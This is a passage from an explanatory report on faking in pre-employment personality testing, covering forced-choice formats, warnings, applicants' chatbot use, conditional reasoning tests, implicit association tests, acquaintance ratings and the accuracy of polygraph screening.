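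Honest applicants benefit more. If the employer hires the top ten, the share of fakers among those hired falls from 70% to 54%. The employer's benefit could also be larger if fakers are worse employees, or if faking does as much damage as the matched studies of real hiring suggest.

The two formats also don't measure quite the same thing. Speer and colleagues found that scores on the two correlated at 0.73 when people answered both honestly and at 0.59 when they faked the forced-choice version. A publisher who converts a rating-scale test into forced choice therefore needs new validity evidence, preferably from applicants. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, a critical review, calls for larger studies that test the same real applicants more than once.

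### Warning applicants not to fake

Some warnings tell applicants that the test can detect faking and that the employer will reject anyone it catches. Others appeal to fairness, or point out that people who fake may end up in a job that doesn't suit them. Dwight and Donovan (2003) pooled earlier experiments and found that warnings lowered scores by about 0.23 standard deviations on average, around half the usual gap in conscientiousness scores between applicants and other people.

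A warning can make hiring fairer for most applicants but also help those who ignore it. Suppose again that 30 of 100 applicants would each add one standard deviation to their scores by faking, and that a warning persuades 15 of them to answer honestly. The table shows each person's chance of getting one of ten jobs.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant who would have been honest anyway | 4% | 6% |
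| Faker who heeds the warning | 24% | 6% |
| Faker who ignores the warning | 24% | 30% |

Applicants who ignore a warning against faking have less competition from other fakers, so they do better than they would have without the warning. If they are also the applicants most willing to break rules at work, the employer becomes slightly more likely to hire them, even though it hires fewer fakers in total.

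Warning applicants that faking will be detected can also hurt honest people. Someone who really does check all her work may choose "agree" instead of "strongly agree" because she worries that a perfect score will look suspicious. If the employer uses a lie scale to reject suspected fakers, it will also reject some honest applicants. Warning applicants that faking could land them in a job that doesn't suit them avoids both problems, but someone who badly needs the wages may not care.

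### Applicants who let a chatbot answer

Forced choice works partly because applicants don't know which of several good answers the employer wants. A chatbot can read the job advertisement and choose for them. Phillips and Robie (2023), in *Can a computer outfake a human?*, gave four chatbots a job description, asked them for ideal answers to a rating-scale test and a forced-choice test, and compared their results with those of students who had faked for the same job. On average, GPT-4 did better than 99.6% of the students on the rating scales and 91.8% on forced choice. If the students' scores followed a bell curve, GPT-4 was about 2.7 standard deviations ahead of the average student on the rating scales and 1.4 on forced choice, so forced choice roughly halved its advantage.

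Most of the other chatbots had more difficulty with the forced-choice test. Hogrefe's *Faking Personality Assessment*, a review from a company that sells such tests, describes a follow-up in which chatbots had particular trouble with forced-choice blocks made of whole phrases. The chatbots were also less successful at faking integrity than at faking more familiar traits. But these models are now old, and newer ones may not have the same trouble with the format.

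People using chatbots don't always fake better than people working unaided. In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) compared 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT in each of two experiments. Without coaching, ChatGPT didn't consistently outperform the adults. The researchers also tried to detect faking with an impression management scale and a list that included invented terms. Coaching hardly changed the impression management scores, but it made ChatGPT less likely to claim knowledge of the invented terms. According to Hogrefe, coached people and coached chatbots got about the same scores on that list, so it no longer helps identify a coached chatbot.

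It is much less clear how many applicants do this. Gartner (2025) reported that 39% of 3,290 job candidates surveyed in late 2024 had used AI when applying. Of those, 29% had used it to write answers to assessment questions, or about 11% of all candidates. Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, asked 5,675 real applicants in 2024 whether they had used such tools on the test they had just taken. Fewer than 3% said they had used only a chatbot or similar tool, but up to 19% said they had combined one with other resources such as search engines.

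A second study of 3,356 applicants in 2025 found that generative AI use had risen, but reports differ on the new figure. HR Reporter's *What’s an effective way to curb genAI use by job candidates?* gives over 23%, while ERE's *Why the Entire Selection Process is Losing Its Signal* (2026) gives nearly 19% for what appears to be the same research. The 2024 figure was either under 3% or as much as 19%, depending on what counted as use, so some of the apparent rise may come from a change in definition.

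In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool examined large samples of real applicants who took two cognitive tests and a personality test before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The changes in average scores were close to zero and went in different directions. This makes widespread, successful cheating unlikely in the period they studied, but a few applicants could have cheated without noticeably changing the average. If 3% of applicants each gained one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.03 standard deviations. If 100 applicants competed for ten jobs, each of those three people would have about a 37% chance of being hired, compared with 9% for everyone else.

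Robie and colleagues also tried three warnings in 2024. One prohibited outside help and mentioned a possible review of the answers, one explained that using AI is unfair to others, and one encouraged applicants to answer authentically to find a suitable job. All three reduced the share who reported using AI, and there was limited evidence that the first worked best. ERE nevertheless recommends stressing job fit rather than giving a purely punitive warning. In the 2025 study, according to HR Reporter, the prohibition cut reported use from over 23% to about 10% without making applicants think the process was less fair.

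But the researchers couldn't observe AI use directly, and applicants who have just read that AI is forbidden have more reason to deny using it, so the drop may reflect both less cheating and more lying. Applicants who admitted using AI also didn't have systematically better job-fit scores, which is another reason to doubt that chatbots have ruined these tests so far.

Employers can go beyond warnings by setting time limits, blocking other programs or supervising the test. Some systems record when an applicant switches to another browser tab, but the applicant may only be looking up a word. HR Reporter notes that many of those who used AI wanted help with difficult questions or confusing instructions, so clearer instructions might prevent some of this use. ERE warns that tracking typing speed or mouse movements could penalise neurodivergent applicants and people who are less used to computers.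 Supervision removes the need to interpret such records, but it costs more and doesn't stop applicants from faking without help.

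## Measuring character indirectly or through other people

People who fill in a forced-choice questionnaire still know that it is about their personality. An employer can try to disguise the test as something else, such as a logic test or a sorting game, or can ask people who know the applicant instead. Disguised tests are hard to fake until people learn how they work, but the one with the most evidence on misconduct predicts it only weakly. Acquaintances' ratings predict job performance better than self-ratings do, but they can also be biased if the applicant chooses who gives them.

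### A logic test that measures aggression

The psychologist Lawrence James based his Conditional Reasoning Test for Aggression on the theory that aggressive people want to see themselves as reasonable, so they develop ways of thinking that make hostile behaviour look sensible. He called these justification mechanisms. Park and Lee (2019), in *Revisiting the Faking Issues of the CRT-A with Koreans*, list six, including the assumptions that friendly acts hide harmful motives and that getting even matters more than keeping a relationship. People are mostly unaware of these assumptions, so they can't report them on a questionnaire, but the assumptions may affect which arguments they find convincing.

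The test has 22 scored items and three ordinary reasoning problems that help to disguise it. Each item has a short passage and four answers. Here is an invented example:

*Managers at a company used to eat alone. Now they have lunch with their staff once a month, and staff complain about managers less often. What is the most likely reason for the fall in complaints?*

| Answer | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|
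| A. People get on better when they talk regularly. | Prosocial | 0 |
| B. Managers use the lunches to find out who the troublemakers are. | Aggressive | 1 |
| C. Lunch is later in the day than breakfast. | Illogical | 0 |
| D. Most companies have more than one manager. | Illogical | 0 |

Both A and B could explain the fall, and B appeals more to someone who expects hostile motives. Answers C and D are there to make the item look like a logic problem, and nearly everyone ignores them. Choosing B once means little, but the usual rule treats 8 or more such answers across the test as a sign of aggression.

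Good items are hard to write. Chu and Zhu (2025), in *Development and validation of the Chinese version of the conditional reasoning test*, give an item about a teacher who doesn't answer a student's question at once. The aggressive answer is to suspect the teacher of deliberately ignoring the question. A student who wants to look good can easily see that this is the wrong choice. Scores on their test correlated at 0.52 with scores on a self-report aggression questionnaire. Chu and Zhu treat this as evidence of validity, but it may also mean that the two tests measure much the same thing, in which case the disguise adds little.

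### How well it predicts misconduct

In 2005, James and colleagues reported an average validity of 0.44 across 11 studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning Tests of Aggression* (Berry, Sackett and Tobares, 2010) included more than twice as many participants and estimated a validity of only 0.16 for counterproductive work behaviour. The estimate for the version sold to employers was 0.10. The table shows what these figures would mean if the test split 200 employees into two equal groups and 100 of the 200 later broke a rule.

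| Validity | Rule-breakers among the 100 high scorers | Rule-breakers among the 100 low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 72 | 28 |
| 0.16 | 58 | 42 |
| 0.10 | 55 | 45 |

The two teams classified some studies differently, but Berry and colleagues got almost the same results when they used James's classifications. The lower estimate therefore seems to come mainly from the additional studies.

Validity rose to between 0.24 and 0.26 when Berry and colleagues left out studies of rare yes-or-no outcomes. Rare outcomes tend to produce low correlations, so these figures may be a fairer measure of the test's validity. But getting caught stealing is one of these outcomes, so the excluded studies still matter to an employer worried about theft.

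It isn't clear that the disguise makes James's test a better predictor than a written integrity test. Even the lower of the two estimates for written tests, 0.32, is above the 0.16 for his, though the comparison is rough because the estimates were corrected differently. Aggression is also different from dishonesty, so a patient, friendly embezzler might do very well on James's test.

### What happens when people learn the secret

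*Measurement issues associated with conditional reasoning tests* (LeBreton, Barksdale and colleagues, 2007) found no significant difference in average aggression scores among students, job applicants and existing employees. On ordinary personality questionnaires, applicants usually look better than people with nothing to gain. The conditional reasoning test also seemed hard to fake as long as people didn't know its purpose.

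Scores shifted when the researchers revealed the test's purpose. According to Park and Lee, people told to make the worst possible impression chose more aggressive answers than people who took the test normally. Another group, who knew the purpose but had to choose the most logical answers, also gave more aggressive ones, perhaps because some of them took "aggression" to mean assertiveness. The experiment shows that people can recognise aggressive answers, which a faker needs to do. But neither group was trying to look good, so it doesn't show how much a job applicant would gain from being able to do this.

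Park and Lee ran a similar experiment with 488 Korean students.

| What the students knew and had to do | Students | Average score out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal instructions | 271 | 6.08 |
| Knew it measured personality; chose the most logical answers | 107 | 5.56 |
| Knew it measured aggression; chose the aggressive answers | 110 | 14.02 |

Knowing that the test measured personality lowered students' scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, although nobody had asked them to look good. Students who were looking for the aggressive answers found about 14 of the 22. Someone who ruled out the illogical answers and guessed between the other two would find 11, so knowing the purpose doesn't make every item obvious. But an aggressive applicant whose honest score is 9 only has to change two answers to get below the cut-off of 8.

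A coach could tell applicants in one sentence to ignore the two silly answers and choose the friendlier of the others. The New York Times and American public radio have both covered how these tests work. Even without this coverage, a test that many people take is unlikely to stay secret. If each applicant has a 1% chance of describing it online, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the first 300 will do so. The test's resistance to faking depends on applicants not knowing how it works, and a publisher can't make the method secret again once it is public.

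Researchers have tried to catch coached applicants by adding items in which the harsh answer is clearly the logical one. For example, a passage might describe a shop that thieves rob every night. One answer says the owner should buy a better lock, and another says the thieves would stop if he trusted them. People who think they are taking a logic test should choose the lock, while a coached applicant may choose trust because it sounds kinder. In one experiment, even people who knew how such items worked did worse than chance at identifying them. But an unusually trusting person might sincerely choose the kind answer, so these items could flag honest people, as lie scales do.

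### Timing how people sort words

The implicit association test (IAT) is a computer task that measures how closely a person associates two ideas. Röhner, Holden and Schütz (2022), in *IAT faking indices revisited*, describe a version for extraversion:

1. The person practises sorting words with two keys, first words about himself and other people, then words such as "sociable" and "reticent".
2. He sorts all the words together. One key is for words about himself and sociable words, and the other is for words about other people and reticent words.
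3. The pairing changes, and after some practice he sorts all the words again. Now words about himself share a key with reticent words.

Someone who thinks of himself as sociable should be faster in step 2 than in step 3. The score is

(average time in step 3 − average time in step 2) / standard deviation of the times

If he averages 900 milliseconds in step 3 and 750 in step 2, and the standard deviation is 300, his score is 0.5. Mistakes add a time penalty.

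An honesty version could use words such as "truthful" and "deceitful". It would measure how readily someone associates himself with honesty, so a thief who considers himself honest could score well.

Reaction times also vary with tiredness and attention, and IAT scores tend to be less stable from one sitting to the next than questionnaire scores. If the correlation between two sittings is 0.5, about three of the ten highest scorers in a group of 100 will be in the top ten again. An employer who relied on one sitting would be choosing partly by luck.

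Most research on whether IATs predict behaviour concerns prejudice and other attitudes. *The Effect of Implicitly Incentivized Faking on Explicit and Implicit Measures* describes the IAT as especially useful for such sensitive subjects, but this doesn't show that it can identify people who will steal. An honesty IAT is unproven for hiring unless its publisher has tested real applicants and recorded their later conduct.

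The same article describes faking an IAT at the first attempt as almost impossible, but people can do it to some extent once they know the format, and more easily if someone explains how. *The autobiographical IAT* reviews a version designed to test whether a memory is true. It describes a mock-crime experiment in which many "guilty" participants made themselves look innocent by slowing down their responses, but only when the experimenters had taught them to do so.

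Röhner and colleagues analysed data from 750 people, some of whom had faked an extraversion IAT. Those who wanted to seem introverted slowed down when words about themselves shared a key with sociable words, and those who wanted to seem extraverted slowed down on the opposite pairing. Both methods worked, but the slowing also helped the researchers identify fakers.

But they detected this by comparing each person's times with those from an earlier sitting, and an employer rarely has results from an honest sitting to compare with. Another detection method needs only one sitting, but Röhner and colleagues report that it did no better than chance in an earlier study of 84 people. *Lying on the Dissection Table* also found that computer programs had more trouble spotting uncoached fakers on IATs than on questionnaires.

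### Asking people who know the applicant

Employers can avoid faked self-descriptions by asking someone else to rate the applicant's personality. Mount, Barrick and Strauss studied such ratings for 105 sales representatives in *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Big Five Personality Factors*. Ratings of conscientiousness and extraversion by supervisors, coworkers and customers predicted performance at least as well as the representatives' own ratings.

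Connelly and Ones later pooled the evidence in *An Other Perspective on Personality* (2010). The table shows how well each kind of rating predicted job performance, after correcting for errors in measuring performance.

| Trait | Self-rating | Rating by one other person |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Openness | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Emotional stability | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.11 | 0.17 |
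| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The figures for other people's ratings come from only six or seven samples, totalling about 1,200 people. The comparison may slightly favour self-ratings, because only the self-rating figures include a correction for the narrow range of people hired. Oh, Wang and Mount (2011), in *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, also found that other people's ratings predicted performance better than self-ratings did. Adding other people's ratings to self-ratings improved the prediction, but adding self-ratings to other people's ratings made no meaningful difference.

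Acquaintances may have the advantage because they have less reason to flatter the person. Connelly and Ones doubted that this was the whole explanation, because people predicted the first impressions they made on strangers about as well as their acquaintances did. If self-flattery were the only problem, acquaintances should have predicted those impressions better too.

In *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality*, which used 291 people's ratings of 97 others, ratings by acquaintances who knew someone only outside work predicted job performance better than self-ratings did. So the advantage of other people's ratings also can't come entirely from colleagues seeing how someone behaves at work, while a self-rating may draw on the person's whole life.

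A third explanation draws on Hogan's view of personality as reputation. Performance ratings are usually someone's opinion too, so one observer's opinion may just be good at predicting another's. Connelly and Ones left out cases where the same supervisor rated both personality and performance, but colleagues who talk to each other may still share a mistaken view. This is a serious limitation for theft, because a careful thief hides it from colleagues and supervisors.

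### Why the choice of referee matters

Each rater has his own quirks, so it helps to ask several. Connelly and Ones estimated that the validity of conscientiousness ratings would rise from 0.29 with one rater to 0.55 with a very large number. The standard formula for averaging ratings gives about 0.40 for three raters and about 0.45 for five.

These gains depend on the raters' errors being unrelated. Five loyal friends may all exaggerate in the applicant's favor, and asking more friends doesn't remove that shared bias.

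Letting applicants choose their own referees creates a bias even if every referee is sincere. Suppose ten former colleagues' opinions of an applicant follow a bell curve. If he names the two who think most highly of him, their average opinion will be about 1.3 standard deviations above the average of all ten. If every applicant could do the same, the ranking of applicants might not change much. But someone who lost friends at work by reporting a colleague's theft may have fewer admirers to choose from, and so may get worse references than the thief.

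Connelly and Ones warn that friends can be unwilling or unable to reveal bad things about someone. A referee who knows that a friend's job depends on the answer has more reason to hold back than a volunteer in a research project.

An employer can keep the applicant from choosing his own referees by asking for particular people, such as his last two supervisors. Limited evidence suggests that the referee's role matters. In the few studies that used ratings of extraversion to predict academic success, the best predictions came from school principals, referees and interviewers, while ratings by friends and classmates did much worse. Supervisors the employer chooses may still not be candid, and some may praise a bad employee to get rid of him.

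### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the applicant must not know or control | Validity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional reasoning test for aggression | That it measures personality, and which answers count | 0.10 to 0.26 for misconduct; 0.14 for job performance | Up to 20–30 minutes per applicant; new tests take a lot of work to develop |
| Implicit association test | How the computer turns response times into a score | Unproven for honesty | A short computer task |
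| Ratings by acquaintances | Who gives the ratings, and what they say | 0.29 for job performance, from one rating of conscientiousness | Several people's time for each applicant |

The times for conditional reasoning tests come from *The added value of implicit motives for management research*, which rates the tests' quality more highly than the validity figures here would support. Forced choice needs less secrecy than either disguised test, and a staged situation needs the most.

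For most employers, ratings by acquaintances are the best of the three, because they predict job performance best and still work when everyone knows their purpose. They are also slow to collect. If five people spend 15 minutes each on every applicant, 100 applicants will take 125 hours. Rating only a shortlist of ten cuts this to 12.5 hours, but if the employer drew up the shortlist from a questionnaire, some applicants may have faked their way onto it.

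## Using a polygraph to test honesty

Questionnaires and references depend on what people choose to say. A polygraph examiner also records how someone's body reacts while answering, on the theory that lying produces stronger reactions than telling the truth. In studies of specific incidents, such as staged thefts, polygraph tests distinguish liars from truthful people much better than chance but still make many mistakes. They are probably less accurate when an agency screens its staff for spies, and because spies are so rare, nearly everyone who fails a screening test is loyal. Polygraph tests also lead some people to confess, but a fake machine might do this as well as a real one.

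### What the examiner records

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by scientists advising the US government, describes the usual equipment. Sensors measure breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductivity, which increases with sweating. The examinee answers yes-or-no questions while the machine records these measurements on a chart.

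Polygraph examiners don't claim that the machine measures lying directly. Fear of getting caught can make someone's heart beat faster, but so can fear of a false accusation. A single reaction means little, so the examiner has to compare reactions to different questions.

In the oldest method, the examiner compares a person's reaction to a question about the crime ("Did you rob the bank on Friday?") with their reaction to an irrelevant one ("Is today Monday?"). The obvious weakness is that most innocent people would also find the first question more alarming. The National Security Agency was still using this method to screen its staff in 2003.

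### The comparison question test

The comparison question test is the most common method worldwide. It adds questions meant to worry innocent people. The sample questions in the table come from *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field*.

| Question | Type | Expected reaction if guilty | Expected reaction if innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you live in the United States? | Neutral | Weak | Weak |
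| Did you ever take something that did not belong to you? | Comparison | Medium | Strong |
| Did you rob the Mart last night? | Relevant | Strong | Medium |

The examiner first interviews the examinee and goes through the questions so that both understand them the same way. To convince the examinee that the machine works, the examiner may also ask him to lie about something trivial and then show him that it detected the lie, though this demonstration is sometimes a trick.

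The comparison question is deliberately broad. Nearly everyone has stolen something at some time, but few people want to admit it to someone investigating a robbery. The examiner expects an innocent person to answer "no" and then worry about that answer. In another version of the test, the examiner tells the examinee to lie on the comparison questions.

The examiner then asks the questions with the sensors attached. There are usually three relevant questions and three comparison questions (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021, *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*). One common way to score the chart is to give each relevant question between −3 and +3 points, with a negative score if the examinee reacted more strongly to it than to a comparison question. Suppose the examiner asks the questions three times and gets totals of −2, −3 and −2, which add up to −7.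 If his rules treat −6 or lower as lying and +6 or higher as truthful, the examinee fails. A total of −5 would have been inconclusive.

The comparison question test assumes that an innocent person worries more about the comparison questions than about the accusation. But someone wrongly suspected of robbery may worry most about the robbery question, because it could send him to prison. The National Research Council also cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. In one set of training examinations, truthful African Americans failed significantly more often than truthful white people, though another set of 375 showed no reliable difference in accuracy.

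Unusually honest people may be at risk too, as they are with lie scales. Someone who has never taken anything can truthfully answer "no" to the comparison question, so she has less reason to react to it. Any reaction to the robbery question then looks more suspicious.

### The concealed information test

The concealed information test is designed to detect whether a suspect recognises details of the crime, not whether he is lying. Suppose a burglar climbed in through a bathroom window and the police have kept this secret. The examiner asks a suspect where the burglar got in and reads out five possibilities: the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony and a room on the second floor. If the suspect is the burglar, he should react most strongly to the bathroom window because he recognises it. Someone who knows nothing about the burglary has no reason to react more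 strongly to the window than to the other four.

An innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer by luck, so the examiner asks several questions of this kind. With five questions, the chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the right answer at least four times is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.007

or about one in 150. The comparison question test offers no such way to calculate a false positive rate in advance. But the calculation works only if all five answers seem equally plausible to an innocent person, and if he hasn't learned the right ones from the news or from the police. The test also assumes that the guilty person noticed these details and remembers them.

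*Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes an early experiment by the psychologist David Lykken in which the concealed information test identified 88% of people who had committed a mock crime and did not flag anyone innocent. Its record outside the laboratory is less clear. Honts and colleagues, who favour the comparison question test, say that the concealed information test has missed many guilty people in real cases.

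*The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test for Field Use* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) describes the test as generally neglected but used successfully by the Japanese police. Even in Japan, though, examiners give only about 5,000 of these tests a year, enough for 0.6% of criminal cases by Honts and colleagues' estimate.

Employers can rarely use the method for screening, because they don't know whether anyone has done anything wrong, let alone the details. Investigators can use it for screening when they have some specific knowledge. For example, interrogators who want to know which of several hundred detainees trained at a particular terrorist camp could ask about its layout.

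### How accurate polygraph tests are in studies

The National Research Council found 57 polygraph studies that met its minimum standards, with 52 sets of results from laboratories and seven from real investigations. In a typical laboratory study, some volunteers commit a mock crime, others don't, and all deny it. Most of the volunteers were students, military trainees or other people who were easy to recruit, and the median study had only 48 volunteers. The Council considered most of the relevant research too weak to qualify for funding from the main US science agencies.

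| Studies | Sets of results | Median accuracy index |
|---|---|---|
| All laboratory studies | 52 | 0.86 |
| Real investigations | 7 | 0.89 |
| Comparison question tests in laboratories | 37 | 0.85 |
| Concealed information tests in laboratories | 13 | 0.88 |

The accuracy index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar's results look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. Guessing would score 0.50, and a perfect test would score 1. The difference between the two methods in the table wasn't statistically significant.

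The percentage of people whom a test classifies correctly depends on the pass mark and the base rate as well as the index, though people often mistake the index for that percentage. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, an index of 0.86 means that the average scores of liars and truthful people differ by about 1.5 standard deviations. A pass mark that fails 10% of truthful people would then catch about 60% of liars, and one that fails 30% would catch about 84%. Across studies in which about 10% of truthful people failed, the tests caught anywhere from 43% to 100% of liars.

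The Council thought these results probably overstate how accurate polygraph tests are in ordinary use. Laboratory conditions are unusually uniform, and the volunteers know exactly what they are lying about. Studies of real investigations have a different problem, because researchers often need a confession to establish who was lying.

Suppose 100 guilty suspects take a polygraph test that is no better than tossing a coin. Fifty fail, the police question them hard, and 20 confess. The 50 who passed go home, and nobody finds out that they were guilty. A researcher who studies only the suspects who confessed will find that all 20 failed the test, and conclude that it has a sensitivity of 100%.

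### The profession's reviews and the critics

The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, published its own review in 2011, partly because of the Council's report. *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, included 38 studies with 3,723 examinations. The association was about to require its members to use techniques with published support. For tests intended as evidence, it wanted an average accuracy of at least 90%, with no more than 20% of results inconclusive. Five combinations of questions and scoring methods met this standard.

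The standard is less demanding than it sounds if the 90% refers only to clear results. A test could then meet it while giving 72 of every 100 people the right result, eight the wrong result and 20 no clear result.

All six members of the review committee belonged to the association, and several were its current or former leaders. They acknowledged that studies of real cases may overestimate accuracy, and noted that one study which relied entirely on confessions had found near-perfect accuracy, as the coin example would predict. While they were finishing their work, the association made its requirement for screening much weaker by deciding to endorse any technique that research had shown to be significantly more accurate than chance. In a large enough study, a test that fails 55% of liars and 45% of truthful people could qualify.

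Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, two critics of the polygraph, concluded in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) that the quality of polygraph research had changed little since 2003 and that the test's error rate was still unknown. They also argued that supporters had misrepresented the Council's report as evidence that the test is at least 90% accurate.

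Honts and colleagues replied with a meta-analysis of 138 sets of results, 59 of which had appeared too late for the Council's review. Their overall estimate is equivalent to an accuracy index of 0.91. They also calculated a sensitivity of 88% and a false positive rate of 16%, but warned that these figures are suspect because the studies used different scoring rules. The researchers have ties to the field. Honts has studied the comparison question test since 1980, and Handler served on the association's 2011 committee.

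Honts and colleagues reported that tests were more accurate when examinees had more at stake. If so, laboratory studies underestimate the polygraph's accuracy, which would answer the complaint that mock crimes are too artificial. But most of the difference was between experiments and real investigations. The correlation between test results and the truth was 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in real investigations. Within the experiments, it was 0.61 when volunteers had nothing to gain and 0.66 when they could earn something, which isn't a statistically significant difference. The higher accuracy in real investigations could therefore come from the higher stakes or from the reliance on confessions to establish the truth.

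Supporters and critics of the polygraph both accept that the comparison question test is better than chance. People who judge honesty from behaviour are right only about 54% of the time, so an investigator may still learn something from a polygraph. *Lie Detection*, a review of many methods, finds that physiological methods work better than judging demeanour but fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

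### Why screening is harder than investigating a crime

An employer can learn little about screening from these results, and Honts and colleagues left out broad pre-employment tests. An examiner investigating a theft can ask whether someone took a particular file yesterday. When he screens staff, he has to ask something like "Have you ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person?" An employee who once mentioned a project to her husband may not know whether the truthful answer is yes, while another who did the same may not even think of it. Such questions are also about as vague as the comparison questions, so an examiner has less reason to expect different reactions to the two.

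Screening job applicants with a polygraph also assumes that past behaviour can predict a different kind of behaviour in the future. The employer wants to know whether an applicant will betray secrets, but the examiner can only ask about other things the applicant has done, such as using drugs. The National Research Council found no plausible theory and no suitable evidence linking such behaviour to later betrayal.

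In its review, the Council found only one study of real screening, which covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The questions covered topics such as criminal convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. The accuracy index was 0.81, lower than in most of the studies the Council accepted, and the study was too flawed for the Council to accept.

A Defense Department study of the test that the Department of Energy used on its staff found an accuracy index of 0.90. But when truthful people failed, the examiners could question them further and remove them from the study if they found an innocent explanation for their reactions. They made no similar effort to remove liars who had failed. This made false positives look rarer than they were.

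In several experiments that imitated screening, examiners couldn't reliably tell which question someone had lied about, even when they could tell that the person was lying. An examiner who suspects a lie usually asks more about the question that seemed to cause the reaction. If he picks the wrong question, a spy may satisfy him by confessing to a minor breach of the rules.

### Looking for 10 spies among 10,000 employees

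To show what happens when an agency screens for something very rare, the National Research Council imagined one with 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it expected from real screening. The agency can choose a strict pass mark that catches most of the spies or a lenient one that fails few loyal employees.

| | Spies, strict | Loyal staff, strict | Spies, lenient | Loyal staff, lenient |
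|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10 | 9,990 |

With the strict pass mark, 1,606 people fail and eight of them are spies. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is therefore 8 / 1,606, which is about 0.5% or one in 201. With the lenient pass mark, it is 2 / 41, or about 4.9%. In general,

P(spy, given a fail) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

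where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false positive rate. For the strict pass mark, these are 0.001, 0.80 and 0.16.

Failing the same test is much stronger evidence of guilt when half of those tested are guilty, as might be the case among criminal suspects. Under the strict pass mark, 4,000 of 5,000 guilty suspects and about 800 of 5,000 innocent ones would fail, so 83% of those who fail would be guilty. An examiner with years of experience in criminal cases may therefore be far too confident that someone who fails a screening test is guilty.

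A pass can also mislead. Each employee has a 0.1% chance of being a spy before the test, and passing with the lenient pass mark lowers this only to 0.08%. The lenient test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but an agency that skipped the test and declared everyone loyal would be right about 99.9% of them.

If the accuracy index were 0.81, as in the airport study, and scores again followed bell curves, a test that caught eight spies would also fail about 3,440 loyal employees. Only about one in 430 of those who failed would be a spy.

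Retesting everyone who failed the strict test would still flag far more loyal employees than spies. If a person's first result had no effect on the second, about 256 loyal employees and six spies would fail again, so someone who failed twice would have only about a 2.4% chance of being a spy. In practice, a loyal employee who reacted strongly the first time will probably do so again, which makes the second test even less useful. Doctors can often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, but the Council found no equivalent for the polygraph.

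The remaining option is to investigate. If each investigation took 40 hours, 1,606 of them would occupy 32 people for a year. Agencies that can't resolve their cases may leave loyal staff under suspicion. A commission on FBI security, cited by the National Research Council, reported that the CIA had at one point accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers concerned were effectively suspended, some for years, and morale suffered badly.

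Agencies seem to avoid this by choosing lenient pass marks. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, only 290 people (3.3%) showed a significant reaction or provided substantive information. A test that fails 3.3% of loyal employees would catch about half the spies if its accuracy index were 0.90, and just over a quarter if it were 0.81.

### Spies who pass

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI didn't arrest him until 1994. One case can't show how often spies pass, but the table suggests that passing twice isn't surprising. If the results of the two tests were unrelated, a spy would have a 4% chance of passing both with the strict pass mark and a 64% chance with the lenient one.

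The FBI responded to the later case of its own agent Robert Hanssen by testing about 700 of its staff. Its director said fewer than 1% had results that remained unresolved. The Council thought Hanssen would probably have passed a test like this. Even if he had taken it three times during 15 years of spying, it probably wouldn't have exposed him before he had done considerable damage.

Spies may also learn to influence the results, since people can consciously alter all the reactions that a polygraph measures. Some laboratory studies suggest that these countermeasures can help liars pass, but nobody has established how well they work against an examiner who is looking for them. The accuracy figures above come mostly from people with no training in countermeasures, while a foreign intelligence service has the motive and the money to train its agents. If five of the ten spies in the table could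 always pass, the strict test would catch about four spies instead of eight and still fail 1,598 loyal employees.

Officials who trust the polygraph too much make an undetected spy more dangerous, because their agency may watch the spy less closely once the spy has passed. The Council met many officials who believed that passing the test "cleared" someone of suspicion.

### Whether the test deters people and makes them confess

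Many supporters of polygraph screening value it less for its accuracy than for how people behave when they expect to be tested. Someone who expects the test to reveal a lie may decide not to steal secrets, or not to apply for the job. If he has already done something wrong, he may confess. Police forces similarly claim that integrity stings deter misconduct.

The National Research Council heard many accounts of people admitting serious offences in polygraph examinations after background checks and ordinary interviews had found nothing. Other evidence later confirmed many of these admissions. But an admission doesn't show that the polygraph can detect lies, because some people confess before the examiner has recorded anything, and others may be responding to a skilled interviewer.

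Psychologists have tested the effect of merely believing in a lie detector with the "bogus pipeline", which Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced in 1971. They attach volunteers to a machine that does nothing, convince them that it can tell what they really think, and compare their answers with those of people who aren't attached to one. When Neal Roese and David Jamieson pooled such experiments in 1993, they found that the fake machine made people give less flattering answers. The National Research Council knew of no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to a fake one. Confessions are therefore poor evidence that the real one is accurate, though the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the two work equally well.

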